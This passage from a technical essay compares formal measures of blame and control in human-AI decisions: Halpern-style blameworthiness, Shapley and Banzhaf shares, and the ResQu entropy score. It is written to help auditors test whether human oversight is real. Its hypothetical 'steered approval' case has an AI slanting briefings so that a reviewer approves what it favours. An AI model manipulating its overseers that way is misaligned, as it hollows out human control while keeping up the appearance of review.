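They also allow for the cost of the alternative. Suppose Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. The probability difference is 1, the largest possible, but few people would blame him. If c is the cost of an act, the degree of blameworthiness relative to a′ is

δ × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

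where N is a number larger than any of the costs. The overall degree is the highest value that any alternative gives. A large N makes cost almost irrelevant, while an N close to the cost of Bob's death brings his blameworthiness close to 0.

This partly solves the problem of the indispensable agent. When the bank could no longer lend without its AI, the manager's power to shut it down passed every test of dependence, although a shutdown would have left people 15 points worse off. If an analyst counts those 15 points as the extra cost of shutting down and sets N at 20, the manager's blameworthiness for the AI's poor loans falls from 1 to 0.25, reflecting how little her option was worth. With N at 100, it would be 0.85. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that N depends on the situation and that the size of the discount is somewhat subjective, so an auditor would have to fix N before looking at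 the case.

Blameworthiness applies to one outcome at a time. In another of their examples, six people will die if nobody pulls a lever. If somebody pulls it, five still die, and the sixth dies with probability 0.2. Someone who leaves the lever alone has a blameworthiness of 0 for the five deaths and, ignoring cost, 0.8 for the sixth. Auditors likewise have to specify the outcome they are testing, because a person with trivial options has full influence over the layout of the report but none over the loan.

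The measure can assign almost no blame to individuals for harm they could have prevented as a group. If each of many fishermen justifiably expects the others to overfish, his own restraint would almost certainly not save the stock, so his blameworthiness is close to 0. The group's blameworthiness is close to 1 because the fishermen could have saved the stock together. Dividing the group's blame among its members requires a further rule, such as the Shapley value.

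### Several agents acting in sequence

Most AI systems act many times, often alongside people and other systems that react to their actions. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study this with a standard model in which several agents act over a series of time steps, each knowing only part of the situation.

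One of Triantafyllou and colleagues' examples closely resembles an override that fires. A bodyguard puts an antidote into either the victim's water or his wine. An assassin watches, then poisons the other drink, and the victim dies. According to the Halpern–Pearl definition, the bodyguard's choice of the water is a cause of the death, because the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. They object that the bodyguard "had no control over the final outcome". Ranking situations by normality doesn't help much, because if it is abnormal for the assassin to poison the drink with the antidote in it, nobody's action is a cause, including the assassin's.

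Their own definition starts from a smallest set of actions that would have had to be different, or fixed in place, to avoid the outcome. It then divides the set according to what each agent knew. An action can be a cause only if its agent would have had the same information in the alternative history. Otherwise the action is part of the background contingency. The bodyguard is no longer a cause, because changing the assassin's action would have been enough by itself.

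Even so, this definition does not fully solve the problem of the standby override. If the override is treated as an agent that acts after the employee, her approval still counts as a cause of a loan that she and the AI both favour. Neither her refusal alone nor switching the override on would stop the loan, but her refusal with the override held off would. Triantafyllou and colleagues use a version of the degree of responsibility that counts fixed actions as well as changed ones, which gives her 1/2 rather than 1, but that is still too high for someone who could not have prevented the loan.

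Triantafyllou and colleagues also found a perverse incentive in the original score. Suppose an assassin poisons a glass of water and would have poisoned it later if he hadn't done so then. For the victim to survive, both the poisoning and the backup plan would have to be different, so the assassin's degree of responsibility is 1/2. Without the backup plan, it would be 1. The researchers propose a family of formulas that ignore an agent's own backup actions, so that the assassin scores 1 in both cases. Scoring any system that could lower its degree of responsibility by preparing to repeat the harm would require this correction.

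Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how often the definitions disagree by simulating a card game in which two teams of two players bid for prizes. They looked for the moves that caused the team under study to fail to win in 250 games. In the version where that team's players make 12 moves between them, the Halpern–Pearl definition wrongly counted at least two moves as parts of causes in most games, and the but-for test wrongly counted at least three. The maximum total change in the players' responsibility after correcting such errors ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the formula. These are errors by the standard that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose, so the experiment is better evidence that the choice of definition matters than that their definition is right. They also assumed full knowledge of every player's strategy and of the chance events in each game, which an auditor would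 rarely have.

### An AI that decides when to ask

*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) applies blameworthiness to a common arrangement in which an AI decides the cases it is confident about and flags the rest for a person. It compares this system with one in which the person decides everything. An error is inevitable if the person working alone would also have made it, and avoidable otherwise. The person is responsible for inevitable errors that the AI flagged. The AI and whoever designed the flagging are responsible for all other errors.

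One case study used 5,863 chest X-rays. A small neural network checked images for pneumonia and passed uncertain ones to a stronger network, which stood in for a doctor. The combined system had an F1 score (an accuracy measure that balances false alarms against missed cases) of 0.831, compared with 0.896 for the stronger network alone. Qi and colleagues counted 73 avoidable errors, 83 inevitable errors that the AI did not flag, and 2 inevitable errors that it did flag. The simulated doctor was therefore responsible for 2 of the 158 errors.

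Asking the doctor would have made no difference to the 83 unflagged inevitable errors. Qi and colleagues still hold the AI responsible for them because a responsible AI should always consider whether to ask, though they acknowledge that this may seem counterintuitive. The rule is sensible for assigning duties, but the result no longer measures influence. The doctor's almost clean record is not a sign of control either, since the system hardly ever consulted the doctor on the cases that went wrong.

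The simulation also leaves out steered approval. A doctor who sees the AI's opinion on a flagged case may make an error that she would have avoided alone. The framework would class that error as avoidable and assign it to the AI "that made the decision", even though the doctor made the decision. A second image classifier is a poor test of this because it would not defer to the first.

In the other case study, GPT-4 replaced one of two human graders of school essays. Agreement with the correct scores was 0.478, where 1 is perfect, and Qi and colleagues reported a blameworthiness of 1 − 0.478 = 0.522. But the correct scores in this dataset come from human graders, so human-only grading is perfect by construction and every disagreement counts against the AI.

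### Objections to the scores

The degree of responsibility, like the verdict on causation, depends on which variables the model includes, so the employee facing the standby override scores 0 if an auditor leaves out V. Halpern also builds the normality ranking into the score, which lowers the employee's score to 0 even when the model includes V. The ranking need not be arbitrary. Psychologists have found that people judge normality by frequency, morality and convention, and the law also sets norms. A seat belt that breaks in a crash may count as a cause of death if it was below the legal standard, but not if it met the standard and the forces were extreme. A regulator could similarly declare in advance that an override working as designed is normal.

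But ranking situations by normality can also hide influence that a person has. Suppose an employee at a working gate approves 97% of proposals. If normality means frequency, a refusal is less normal than an approval, so the situation in which she refuses does not count, and her approval is not a cause of the loan. Her score is 0 even though her button works every time. If the norm is instead that reviewers should refuse bad loans, her approval of a bad loan scores 1. The moral norm is more useful for oversight, but somebody has to decide which loans are bad before computing the score.

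Another objection is that the measure counts every change equally. A reviewer scores 1/2 if one other change would make the outcome depend on her choice, whether that change is a colleague voting differently or the board abandoning the whole system. Chockler and Halpern suggest weighting the variables. Suppose one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch and another dumps 100, and either load alone would break it. Both score 1/2 without weights, but weighting by pounds gives 0.9 and 0.1. (In their own version the porch holds 999 pounds, so removing either load would save it, and both people should score 1 with or without weights.) Weights do not distinguish the only voter in a 1–0 election from a winning voter in a 100–99 election. Both score 1 because no other vote has to change. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name than "degree of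 responsibility".

For a test of control, the most important objection is that a judgment about one past event is of little use for predicting the future. One example from the literature is a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If a cold costs $300, spraying does $30 of expected damage. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spraying caused it is 1/3, so the expected damage is $100. Both figures are correct, but only the first helps the farmer decide whether to spray next year.

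An auditor can reduce the overstatement of influence by averaging the degree of responsibility over many situations, as the degree of blame already does, but this does not eliminate it. If ten committee members vote by flipping fair coins, the eleventh member's expected responsibility for the victory of the side she backs is about 0.40, while her vote raises that side's chance of winning by only about 0.25. The gap comes from victories in which she was one cause among several and her side would have won without her. The gap is larger for the standby override. An employee who approves a loan without knowing which outcome the AI favours has an expected responsibility of 1/2 for the grant, because half the time the AI agrees with her and the override stays off. Yet her approval does not make the grant more likely. The auditor has to average the differences she makes to the outcome to get a score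 of 0 for her, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula does.

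## Dividing an outcome between people and AI with the Shapley value

Degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total, so they do not show how to divide one result among the people who produced it. The Shapley value is the standard way to do that. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, and researchers have since applied it to shared costs and to blame.

The calculation starts with a function v that gives a number to every possible group of parties, or coalition. The marginal contribution of party i to a coalition S is the amount that v rises when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). The Shapley value averages this contribution over all the orders in which the parties could join:

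φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of parties, and the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The factorial fraction is the proportion of orderings of the parties in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Two parties can join in only two orders. Suppose an employee working alone would catch 60% of bad loans, an AI working alone would catch 80%, and together they catch 90%. If the employee joins first, she contributes 60 percentage points. If she joins second, she contributes 10. Her Shapley value is the average, 35. The AI contributes 80 if it joins first and 30 if it joins second, so its value is 55, and the two values add up to 90.

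*MACIE* (2025), a method for explaining how groups of AI agents behave, lists four axioms that the Shapley value satisfies. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the value of the full group. Symmetry requires equal shares for parties that contribute equally. The null player axiom gives 0 to a party that adds nothing to any coalition. Additivity requires each party's share of two combined problems, such as bad mortgages and bad car loans, to equal the sum of its shares in each. *Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four.

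### What a coalition is worth

The axioms do not specify v, and the choice of v can determine the result. One option is to set v(S) to 1 if the members of S can guarantee that the bank grants the loan (O = 1) whatever the others do, and to 0 otherwise. Together, the person and the AI can guarantee a grant in all six cases, so the shares depend on what each can guarantee alone.

| Case | Person can guarantee a grant alone | AI can guarantee a grant alone | Person's share | AI's share |
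|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working gate | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Inert button | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Steered approval | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Standby override | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Trivial options | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| Informed agreement | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |

The person's shares match the average causal effects. The employee facing the standby override gets 0, which is better than the degree of responsibility of 1 she gets whenever she agrees with the AI. But her share is 0 only if the override is treated as part of the system. If an auditor counts it as a third party that is free to fire or not, any two of the three can guarantee a grant and none can do so alone, so each gets 1/3, even though nothing at the bank has changed. Since the override fires automatically, the auditor should not count it as a party.

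Under steered approval, the employee's share is 1 because the calculation treats her as free to press either button. If the auditor instead models her choice as a response to the briefing, H = W becomes one of the system's equations. The AI can then guarantee a grant by arguing for one, while she can't guarantee any outcome, so her share falls to 0 and the AI's rises to 1.

Applying the second model to every case would also take away the competent reviewer's share. Under informed agreement, the employee's choice would become a fixed response to the file. Neither party could guarantee a grant, because a bad file would lead to a refusal whatever the AI proposed, so both would get a share of 0. An auditor who uses this model should look at the AI's share, which is 1 under steered approval and 0 under informed agreement.

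*MACIE* uses a different v, based on the expected change in the outcome. Members of a coalition follow the policies they have learned, and everyone else follows a baseline policy. Suppose that under steered approval, the AI argues for granting 90% of loans, and the baseline for both parties is a coin flip. If only the AI follows its learned policy, the employee ignores the briefing and grants 50%. If only the employee follows hers, she obeys a random briefing and again grants 50%. Together they grant 90%, so each gets half of the 40-point change. The employee's share is therefore one half, compared with 1 and 0 in the earlier calculations for the same office.

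The contribution measured also depends on the baseline. An employee at a working gate who approves 97% of proposals contributes +47 points if the baseline is a coin flip and −3 if it is automatic approval.

In work on teams of language models, v is often a score for the task. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the marks that a subset of three agents earns on medical questions. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) uses a reward for accuracy. The exact calculation requires too much computation, so the paper credits each agent with the reward lost when that agent is removed from a completed run. This is the but-for test again, so if two agents caught the same error, neither would get credit for it.

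Qi and colleagues object that the Shapley value may assign more of the blame to agents who contribute more to a task. This is a good reason not to use contribution to the task as v when assigning blame, but a different v avoids the problem.

### Ten signatures

Suppose a loan goes through only if an employee and an AI both approve it. The Shapley value gives each a share of 1/2. The vendor then splits the AI into nine components, which check income, identity, fraud and so on, and the loan now needs approval from the employee and all nine components. If the ten join one at a time, only the last to join makes the loan possible. Each is last in a tenth of the possible orders, so the employee's share falls to 1/10.

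She can still veto every loan she could veto before, and her share fell only because the vendor redrew the diagram of the AI. Under efficiency and symmetry, ten parties with the same formal power must split a total of 1 equally. Adding people can dilute the AI's share in the same way. If nine employees and one AI must all consent, the people together hold 9/10 of the total, but the AI can still block every loan.

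Political scientists met a similar problem when measuring voting power. The Shapley–Shubik index is the Shapley value with v(S) = 1 if coalition S can pass a measure and 0 otherwise. The Banzhaf index uses the same marginal contributions but gives every coalition the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. A party's Banzhaf index is therefore the probability that its vote decides the result if each other party votes by flipping a fair coin.

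| Arrangement | Shapley–Shubik index for one person | Banzhaf index for the same person |
|---|---|---|
| Person and one AI must both consent | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Person must consent, and so must at least one of two AIs | 2/3 | 3/4 |
| Majority vote among eleven people | 1/11 (about 0.09) | 252/1,024 (about 0.25) |
| Person and nine AI components must all consent | 1/10 | 1/512 (about 0.002) |

The Shapley–Shubik index divides a fixed prize, or a fixed amount of power, among the voters. The Banzhaf index measures how often a vote would be decisive, and the voters' indices need not add up to 1. In the second arrangement, each AI has a Banzhaf index of 1/4, and the total is 1.25.

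The Banzhaf question is closer to the right one for a test of control, and for the eleven voters it gives exactly the average causal effect. But it makes the dilution much worse, because it treats each component's consent as an independent coin flip, and nine coins rarely all land heads. Real components don't behave this way. If all nine run on the same model and consent together to 90% of loans, the employee's choice decides the outcome on 90% of them. An auditor who knows how often the components consent should use that frequency, which means returning to the average causal effect.

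### Blame in groups

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula gave each of the overfishing fishermen a blameworthiness close to 0. In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) first measure how much the group could have lowered the probability of the bad outcome by coordinating. They then discount this by the cost of coordinating, as the original formula does for individuals. Even the group may have little blame if the fishermen have no common language, because coordinating would be so difficult, but it has a lot if they could easily have fined anyone who overfished.

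Friedenberg and Halpern then use the group's blameworthiness as v and divide it with the Shapley value. They replace the null player and additivity axioms with strong monotonicity. Under this axiom, if a person's marginal contribution to every group's blame is at least as high in one scenario as in another, that person should get at least as much blame in the first scenario. The Shapley value is again the only division that satisfies this axiom together with efficiency and symmetry.

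This division still assigns each fisherman little blame. A group's blameworthiness cannot exceed 1, so if the 100 fishermen are all alike, each gets at most 0.01. Friedenberg and Halpern call such low individual blame problematic in the original formula, but their own division has the same result. The more useful part of their proposal is its measure of the group's blameworthiness.

Their longer example is a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill. Five members vote no. One of them believed that each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could raise everyone's chance by 5n percentage points through social pressure, at a cost of 100n, and that changing her own vote would cost a further 2,000. On these beliefs, the committee's blameworthiness is 0.390 and hers is 0.073. If she had believed that changing her vote would cost 500,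 the committee's figure would be the same but hers would be 0.120.

If social pressure were less effective and added only 3n points, the committee's blameworthiness would fall to 0.317 and hers would rise to 0.079, because her own vote matters more when the group has fewer good alternatives. A rise in one reviewer's score can therefore mean that people as a group have lost options.

### Blame for a series of decisions

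*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies how to divide blame among agents who act together over many steps and do worse than they could have. The total to divide is the inefficiency, which is the expected reward of the best joint policy minus that of the policies the agents followed. The value of a coalition is the most its members could have raised the expected reward by changing their own policies while everyone else kept theirs.

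Triantafyllou and colleagues consider seven properties that a method might have:

- Validity: the total blame never exceeds the inefficiency.
- Efficiency: the total blame equals the inefficiency.
- Rationality: no group gets more blame than the improvement it could have made.
- Symmetry: agents that contribute equally get equal blame.
- Invariance: an agent that makes no difference to any group gets none.
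- Contribution monotonicity: an agent's blame depends only on its marginal contributions and never falls when they rise.
- Performance monotonicity: an agent never gets more blame for switching to a policy that performs at least as well, given what the others do.

They compare five methods. Marginal contribution assigns each agent blame equal to the improvement it could have made alone. Max-efficient rationality assigns as much total blame as possible without breaking the rationality condition. Average participation, their own proposal, divides each group's possible improvement equally among the members who contribute to it, then averages over groups.

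| Property | Max-efficient rationality | Marginal contribution | Shapley | Banzhaf | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Efficiency | No | No | Yes | No | Weaker version |
| Rationality | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Symmetry | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invariance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Contribution monotonicity | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
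| Performance monotonicity | No | Yes | No | No | Weaker version |

No method can combine efficiency, symmetry, invariance and performance monotonicity. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove this using a game in which two agents each pick 0, 1 or 2. They earn 0.9 if either picks 1. Otherwise they earn 2 if at least one picks 2, and nothing if both pick 0.

1. Both pick 0 and earn nothing, so the inefficiency is 2. Either could have fixed this alone by picking 2. By symmetry, each gets a blame of 1.
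2. The first agent switches to 1, and they earn 0.9. The inefficiency falls to 1.1.
3. The second agent can no longer improve anything, since every pair that includes a 1 earns 0.9. By invariance it gets no blame, and by efficiency the first agent gets all 1.1.

The first agent improved the result, and its blame rose from 1 to 1.1.

One of the experiments is structured much like human oversight. An agent steers a character across a grid with hazards, and a second agent, the overseer, can override it for a small penalty. Triantafyllou and colleagues varied the accuracy of the overseer's model of the first agent and had the overseer act optimally according to that model. Performance is best when the model is correct, so the overseer's blame should be lowest then. Marginal contribution and average participation met this condition, but the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index did not. Under the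 Shapley value, the overseer could have reduced its blame by acting on a less accurate model of the first agent.

In an experiment on coordination, the Shapley value did better than marginal contribution and the Banzhaf index, because the blame it assigned always added up to the team's inefficiency. Four agents all made the wrong choice, and the experiment varied the minimum number who had to change for the team to succeed. When one was enough, marginal contribution assigned each agent blame for the whole failure, so the total was too high. When two were needed, marginal contribution assigned no blame, because no agent could have succeeded alone, and the Banzhaf index assigned too much.

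Triantafyllou and colleagues also tested what happens when an investigator has to estimate the agents' policies. Using the best estimate in the Shapley formula typically gave an agent too much blame. A cautious version never did, but it assigned less blame in total as the uncertainty grew, so a company that kept poor logs would receive less blame.

### What the parties could have avoided

In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) apply the guarantee approach to outcomes that depend on chance. A coalition's value is the lowest probability to which everyone outside it could have reduced the bad outcome, given what its members actually did.

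In their example, two self-driving cars approach a junction in snow and neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, the first would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6, and they crash only if neither stops. With both cars' decisions fixed, the probability of a crash is 1. If only the first car's is fixed, the second can brake and bring it down to 0.6. If only the second car's is fixed, it comes down to 0.2. If both are free to brake, it is 0.12. The degrees of responsibility are

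First car: ½ (0.6 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.2) = 0.64

Second car: ½ (0.2 − 0.12) + ½ (1 − 0.6) = 0.24

The car with better brakes gets more responsibility because it had more power to prevent the crash. The two figures add up to 0.88, which Mu and Najib call the attributable value. The other 0.12 is risk that neither car could have removed. This is better than dividing a total of 1, because there is no responsibility to share if nobody could have made an outcome less likely.

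Contrary to their claim, an agent's responsibility for "A or B" can exceed the sum of its responsibilities for A and for B. Suppose an employee can choose software that always fails at exactly one of two branches, each equally likely, or software that fails at both branches half the time and at neither otherwise. She chooses the first. Each branch had a 50% chance of failure either way, so her responsibility is 0 for a failure at branch A and 0 for one at branch B. But a failure at one or more branches was certain, and the other software would have reduced that probability to 50%, so her responsibility for it is 0.5. An auditor who checked each branch separately would miss this responsibility.

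Mu and Najib also let agents trade responsibility against reward by subtracting a multiple of each agent's degree of responsibility from its payoff. In the worked example, the cars settle on braking with probabilities of 0.42 and 0.625. These numbers are unreliable because the formula used to calculate them gives a crash probability of 0 when neither car brakes, instead of the correct value of 1 used in the earlier calculation.

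### Shares and control

The main objection to using the Shapley value as a test of control is that it measures a fair share of a total, which is different from control. For example, one bank might require both an employee and an AI to approve each loan, while another lets either approve it alone. The Shapley value is 1/2 for each party at both banks, but only the employee at the first bank can stop a loan the AI has approved.

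Dividing a fixed total also means that one party's share can grow only if another's shrinks. But one party can gain control without another losing any. For example, if three reviewers can each block a dangerous command, each still has a full veto after a fourth reviewer with the same power is added.

Friedenberg and Halpern discuss two versions of this worry. The first comes from the philosopher David Cooper, who argued in 1968 that a group's responsibility is not always divisible, just as no ingredient of a good stew accounts for a definite part of its flavour. Friedenberg and Halpern say he would probably reject efficiency in such cases. The second comes from joint and several liability, a legal rule under which an injured person can recover the full damages from any one defendant. They reply that courts consider more than blame when they impose penalties, and that shares of blame will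 probably still matter when the defendant who paid tries to recover money from the others. That seems right, but it only supports using the Shapley value to divide a payment.

Defenders can answer the dilution example by treating all the automation as one party and all the people as another. The employee's share is then 1/2, however many components the vendor creates. This works when one company runs everything, but it is harder to justify when the components belong to rival firms or when some of the people have conflicting interests.

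A better approach is to report the coalition values before averaging them. An auditor can ask separately whether the person alone can guarantee a grant and whether she alone can guarantee a refusal, scoring 1 for yes and 0 for no. The person scores 1 and 1 at a working gate, and 0 and 0 with an inert button. The employee at the first bank scores 0 and 1, and the one at the second scores 1 and 0. The employee whose consent is required still scores 0 and 1 when there are nine AI components instead of one.

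## The share of the outcome that the automation does not explain

The Shapley value requires a figure for every coalition, including groups that never worked on their own. A measure from engineering needs only a record of what the automation did and what happened. The person apparently added nothing if an observer could predict every outcome from the automation's behaviour, and apparently decided the outcome if that behaviour doesn't help predict it. Douer and Meyer (2018) turned this idea into a formula in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*.

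Their model splits a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and implementing the action. The person and the machine can both take part in the first three, and either can use the other's results. In the loan office, the AI and the employee might each read part of the file, estimate the risk of default and choose an outcome, after which the bank grants or refuses the loan. The comparative human responsibility, or ResQu score, is

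Ent(O | the automation's variables) / Ent(O)

The automation's variables are everything it measured, inferred and chose. The score is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once somebody knows all of these variables, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome. It ranges from 0 to 1.

### A weapon that needs permission

Douer and Meyer's main example is a weapon system that detects objects and classifies each as a target or as harmless. An operator then decides whether to engage, and she can overrule the machine in either direction. Her decision always determines the outcome, so O = H on every run, and the score becomes Ent(H | W) / Ent(H), where W is the machine's classification. This is the share of the uncertainty about her decision that remains once the classification is known.

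Douer and Meyer calculate it with signal detection theory, a standard way to model decisions based on unclear evidence. The operator and the machine each measure the object separately. The measurements for targets and for harmless objects follow two overlapping bell curves, and the detection sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the peaks in standard deviations. With a neutral threshold, a detector with a d′ of 1 is wrong about 31% of the time, and one with a d′ of 3 about 7%.

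The operator knows how reliable the machine is and combines its classification optimally with her own measurement. If the machine classifies an object as a target, she engages on weaker evidence than she would require alone, and if it classifies the object as harmless, she requires stronger evidence. The more reliable the machine is, the further apart these two thresholds are and the more often she agrees with it.

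Her score therefore rises with her own sensitivity and falls with the machine's. When both have the same priorities, she scores below 20% if the machine is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and close to 0 if it is more than three times as sensitive. If they are equally sensitive, she scores 40–60% when both are good and 60–80% when both are poor, because poor advice is hardly worth following. Her score is also higher when their priorities differ. With a machine three times as sensitive as she is, she scores under 10% if their thresholds are similar, but 40–50% if one threshold is more than ten times the other. So a person's share can rise because the machine's advice has become less useful to her.

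Douer and Meyer conclude that policies of keeping a "human in the loop" can be misleading, because the operator in their example has full authority and may still contribute very little. They also compare two designs that people often treat as very different. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only if the operator authorises it, whereas with a human on the loop, it fires at what it classifies as a target unless she stops it. Both designs get the same score because the same variables describe them, but this holds only if she always decides in time. If she leaves her post for an hour, the weapon in the first design doesn't fire during that hour, while the weapon in the second fires at everything it classifies as a target.

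The model leaves out time and assumes stationarity, meaning that the probabilities stay the same throughout. An operator who learns, tires or comes to trust the machine violates this assumption. The general formula doesn't assume that the person is rational, but the weapon results do, and they also assume that she knows exactly how good the machine is.

### Students as quality inspectors

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University played quality inspectors who had to reject defective items. Each item was a rectangle on a screen, and the defective ones (40%) were longer on average. A red or green square showed an automatic system's classification. Participants gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost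 two for accepting a defective one.

For half the participants, the two kinds of rectangle overlapped heavily, so their d′ was 1. The other half had a d′ of 2.3. Everyone did 100 trials with a system whose d′ was 1 and 100 with one whose d′ was 2.3, and the first 50 trials with each system were for learning. In a second experiment, 30 other students, all with a d′ of 1, used two systems that both had a d′ of 2.3. One system had a threshold suited to the participants' payoffs, while the other had a threshold so cautious that it flagged 65% of the good items as defective.

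| Participant's d′ | System's d′ | Predicted score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3 | 12% | 43% |
| 1 (second experiment) | 2.3, very cautious | 73% | 85% |

Douer and Meyer report a correlation of 0.98 between the predicted and measured averages, and conclude that the model can predict what people do. This conclusion is fair for the ordering of the averages, but there are only six of them. The prediction was also off by more than 30 percentage points whenever a weak inspector had a much better system with suitable priorities, which is the situation most like working with advanced AI.

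Much of the extra "responsibility" that participants showed in that situation consisted of mistakes. In the model, a weak inspector with the better system should overrule it on only about 1.6% of items. That leaves about 0.12 of the 0.98 bits of uncertainty about her choice, which gives the predicted 12%. The thresholds that participants used imply overruling it on nearly 10% of items. Their combined sensitivity with the system was 2.0, below the 2.3 of the system alone, so they would have done better by copying the coloured square every time.

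Participants also rated how much they had contributed. Their average ratings closely followed the measured scores, but a statistical analysis suggested that they based these ratings more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had contributed. These findings all come from students doing a simple task with instant feedback, which reviewers of loans or weapons rarely get.

### Judging a single event

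*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the formula to a cheese factory. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About one alert in 4,000 is false, and flushing a tank that still contains milk costs about 5,040 shekels. Leaving the control room to check a tank that turns out to be empty costs about 750 shekels in delays. The operators estimated that they could judge on their own, with 90% accuracy, whether a tank was empty. On these figures, they should obey every alert, even when they suspect that it is false, which gives them a ResQu score of 0.

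Douer and colleagues then described an accident to five people at the factory. An operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The operator among the five thought him only slightly responsible. The shift supervisor considered him fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed with the supervisor. Douer and colleagues treat the four harsher judgments as a bias, although they acknowledge that five people's answers are only anecdotal evidence.

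The four may have had a point, because in the story the supervisor had filled that tank half an hour before the alert, and a tank normally lasts about four hours. Given the factory's costs, checking is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds 13%, and the operator could have telephoned the supervisor at almost no cost. The score of 0 describes a policy averaged over thousands of alerts, so it can't be used to judge whether he should have been suspicious of this one.

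In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) keep the original formula for repeated decisions and add two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. Let p be the probabilities that a rational person would assign using all the information available to her, p_A the probabilities based on the automation's information alone, and p_P those based on her own alone. Her share is

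D(p, p_A) / [D(p, p_A) + D(p, p_P)]

where D is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The other measure rates how reasonable her action was. It is e^(U − U*), where U is the expected value of what she did and U* that of the best available action, so the best action scores 1.

In their example, 20% of items are signals that the person should accept. The machine classifies an item as a signal, and its evidence alone puts the probability that the item is one at 72%. Her own measurement alone puts it at 1%. Together they give 8%, which is much closer to her estimate than to the machine's, so her share of the information is 79%. She rejects the item, which turns out to be a signal, and loses 20 points. But given what she knew, rejecting had an expected value of 7.6 and accepting −8.4, so her decision gets the full score for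 reasonableness.

The information share improves on the average score in one respect. If the person and the machine have independent and equally convincing evidence, she gets 1/2 even when they agree. However, to calculate the share, an investigator has to find out what she noticed at the time and assume that she made the best possible use of it.

A less obvious flaw is that the reasonableness score depends on the units used to measure value. An action worth 1 point less than the best one scores 0.37. If the investigator measures the same difference in tenths of a point, it becomes 10 and the score falls to 0.00005.

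None of these measures accounts for how long a person has to decide. Douer and Meyer named this as future work in 2018 and again in 2023. They also suggest computing the average score only over periods when behaviour is stable, which leaves out the time when a reviewer is coming to rely on a new system.

### Two opposite errors

In the six cases, the automation's variables are W and, for the standby override, V. The working gate scores 1, because knowing the proposal doesn't help predict the outcome. The other five score 0, because O equals W on every run.

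Four of these zeros seem right. The score does particularly well on steered approval, where the average causal effect and the degree of responsibility are both 1. It also avoids a weakness of the degree of responsibility, because it is 0 for the standby override whether or not the auditor includes V in the model.

The score of 0 for informed agreement is a false alarm. The employee in that case reads the file, reaches the right answer and would have rejected a wrong proposal. She scores 0 only because the AI also reached the right answer. An auditor can calculate ResQu from an ordinary log, but cannot use that log to tell her apart from the employee who follows a slanted briefing.

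A milder form of this error also affects the signal-detection results. Douer and Meyer claim that the score approaches 1 as the machine's sensitivity becomes very small relative to the person's. This is true if the machine gets worse, but not if the person gets better. Suppose an inspector in the student experiment were infallible and used the system with a d′ of 2.3. She would not need its advice, but because the system classifies 87% of items correctly, it would still predict most of her decisions, and her score would be about 0.55. Their proof wrongly treats two detectors that ignore each other as statistically independent, when both are responding to the same items. If the system became infallible too, her score would fall to 0, even though this would be a case of informed agreement.

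The measure can also make the opposite error and reward independence that has no value. An employee at a working gate who decides every loan by tossing a coin scores 1, because the AI's proposal doesn't help predict the coin. She affects the outcome, but few people would want her as an overseer. A conscientious colleague who reads the files and often agrees with a competent AI scores lower.

The person can even score 1 without having any influence. Suppose the bank ignores her button and a faulty program grants loans at random. If the auditor has no record of the program's random numbers, the AI's proposal explains none of the outcome, so the person scores 1. Douer and Meyer rule this out by assuming that the system has no internal noise, so that anything the automation doesn't explain must come from the person. An auditor would have to verify this assumption before using the score.

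### Cutting the arrow

Counting only the uncertainty that her choice resolves removes the noise problem. This quantity is the conditional mutual information, I(H; O | W), which measures how much knowing H reduces uncertainty about O once W is known. It is 0 for the bank that grants loans at random. When H and W together determine O, it equals the numerator of the ResQu score.

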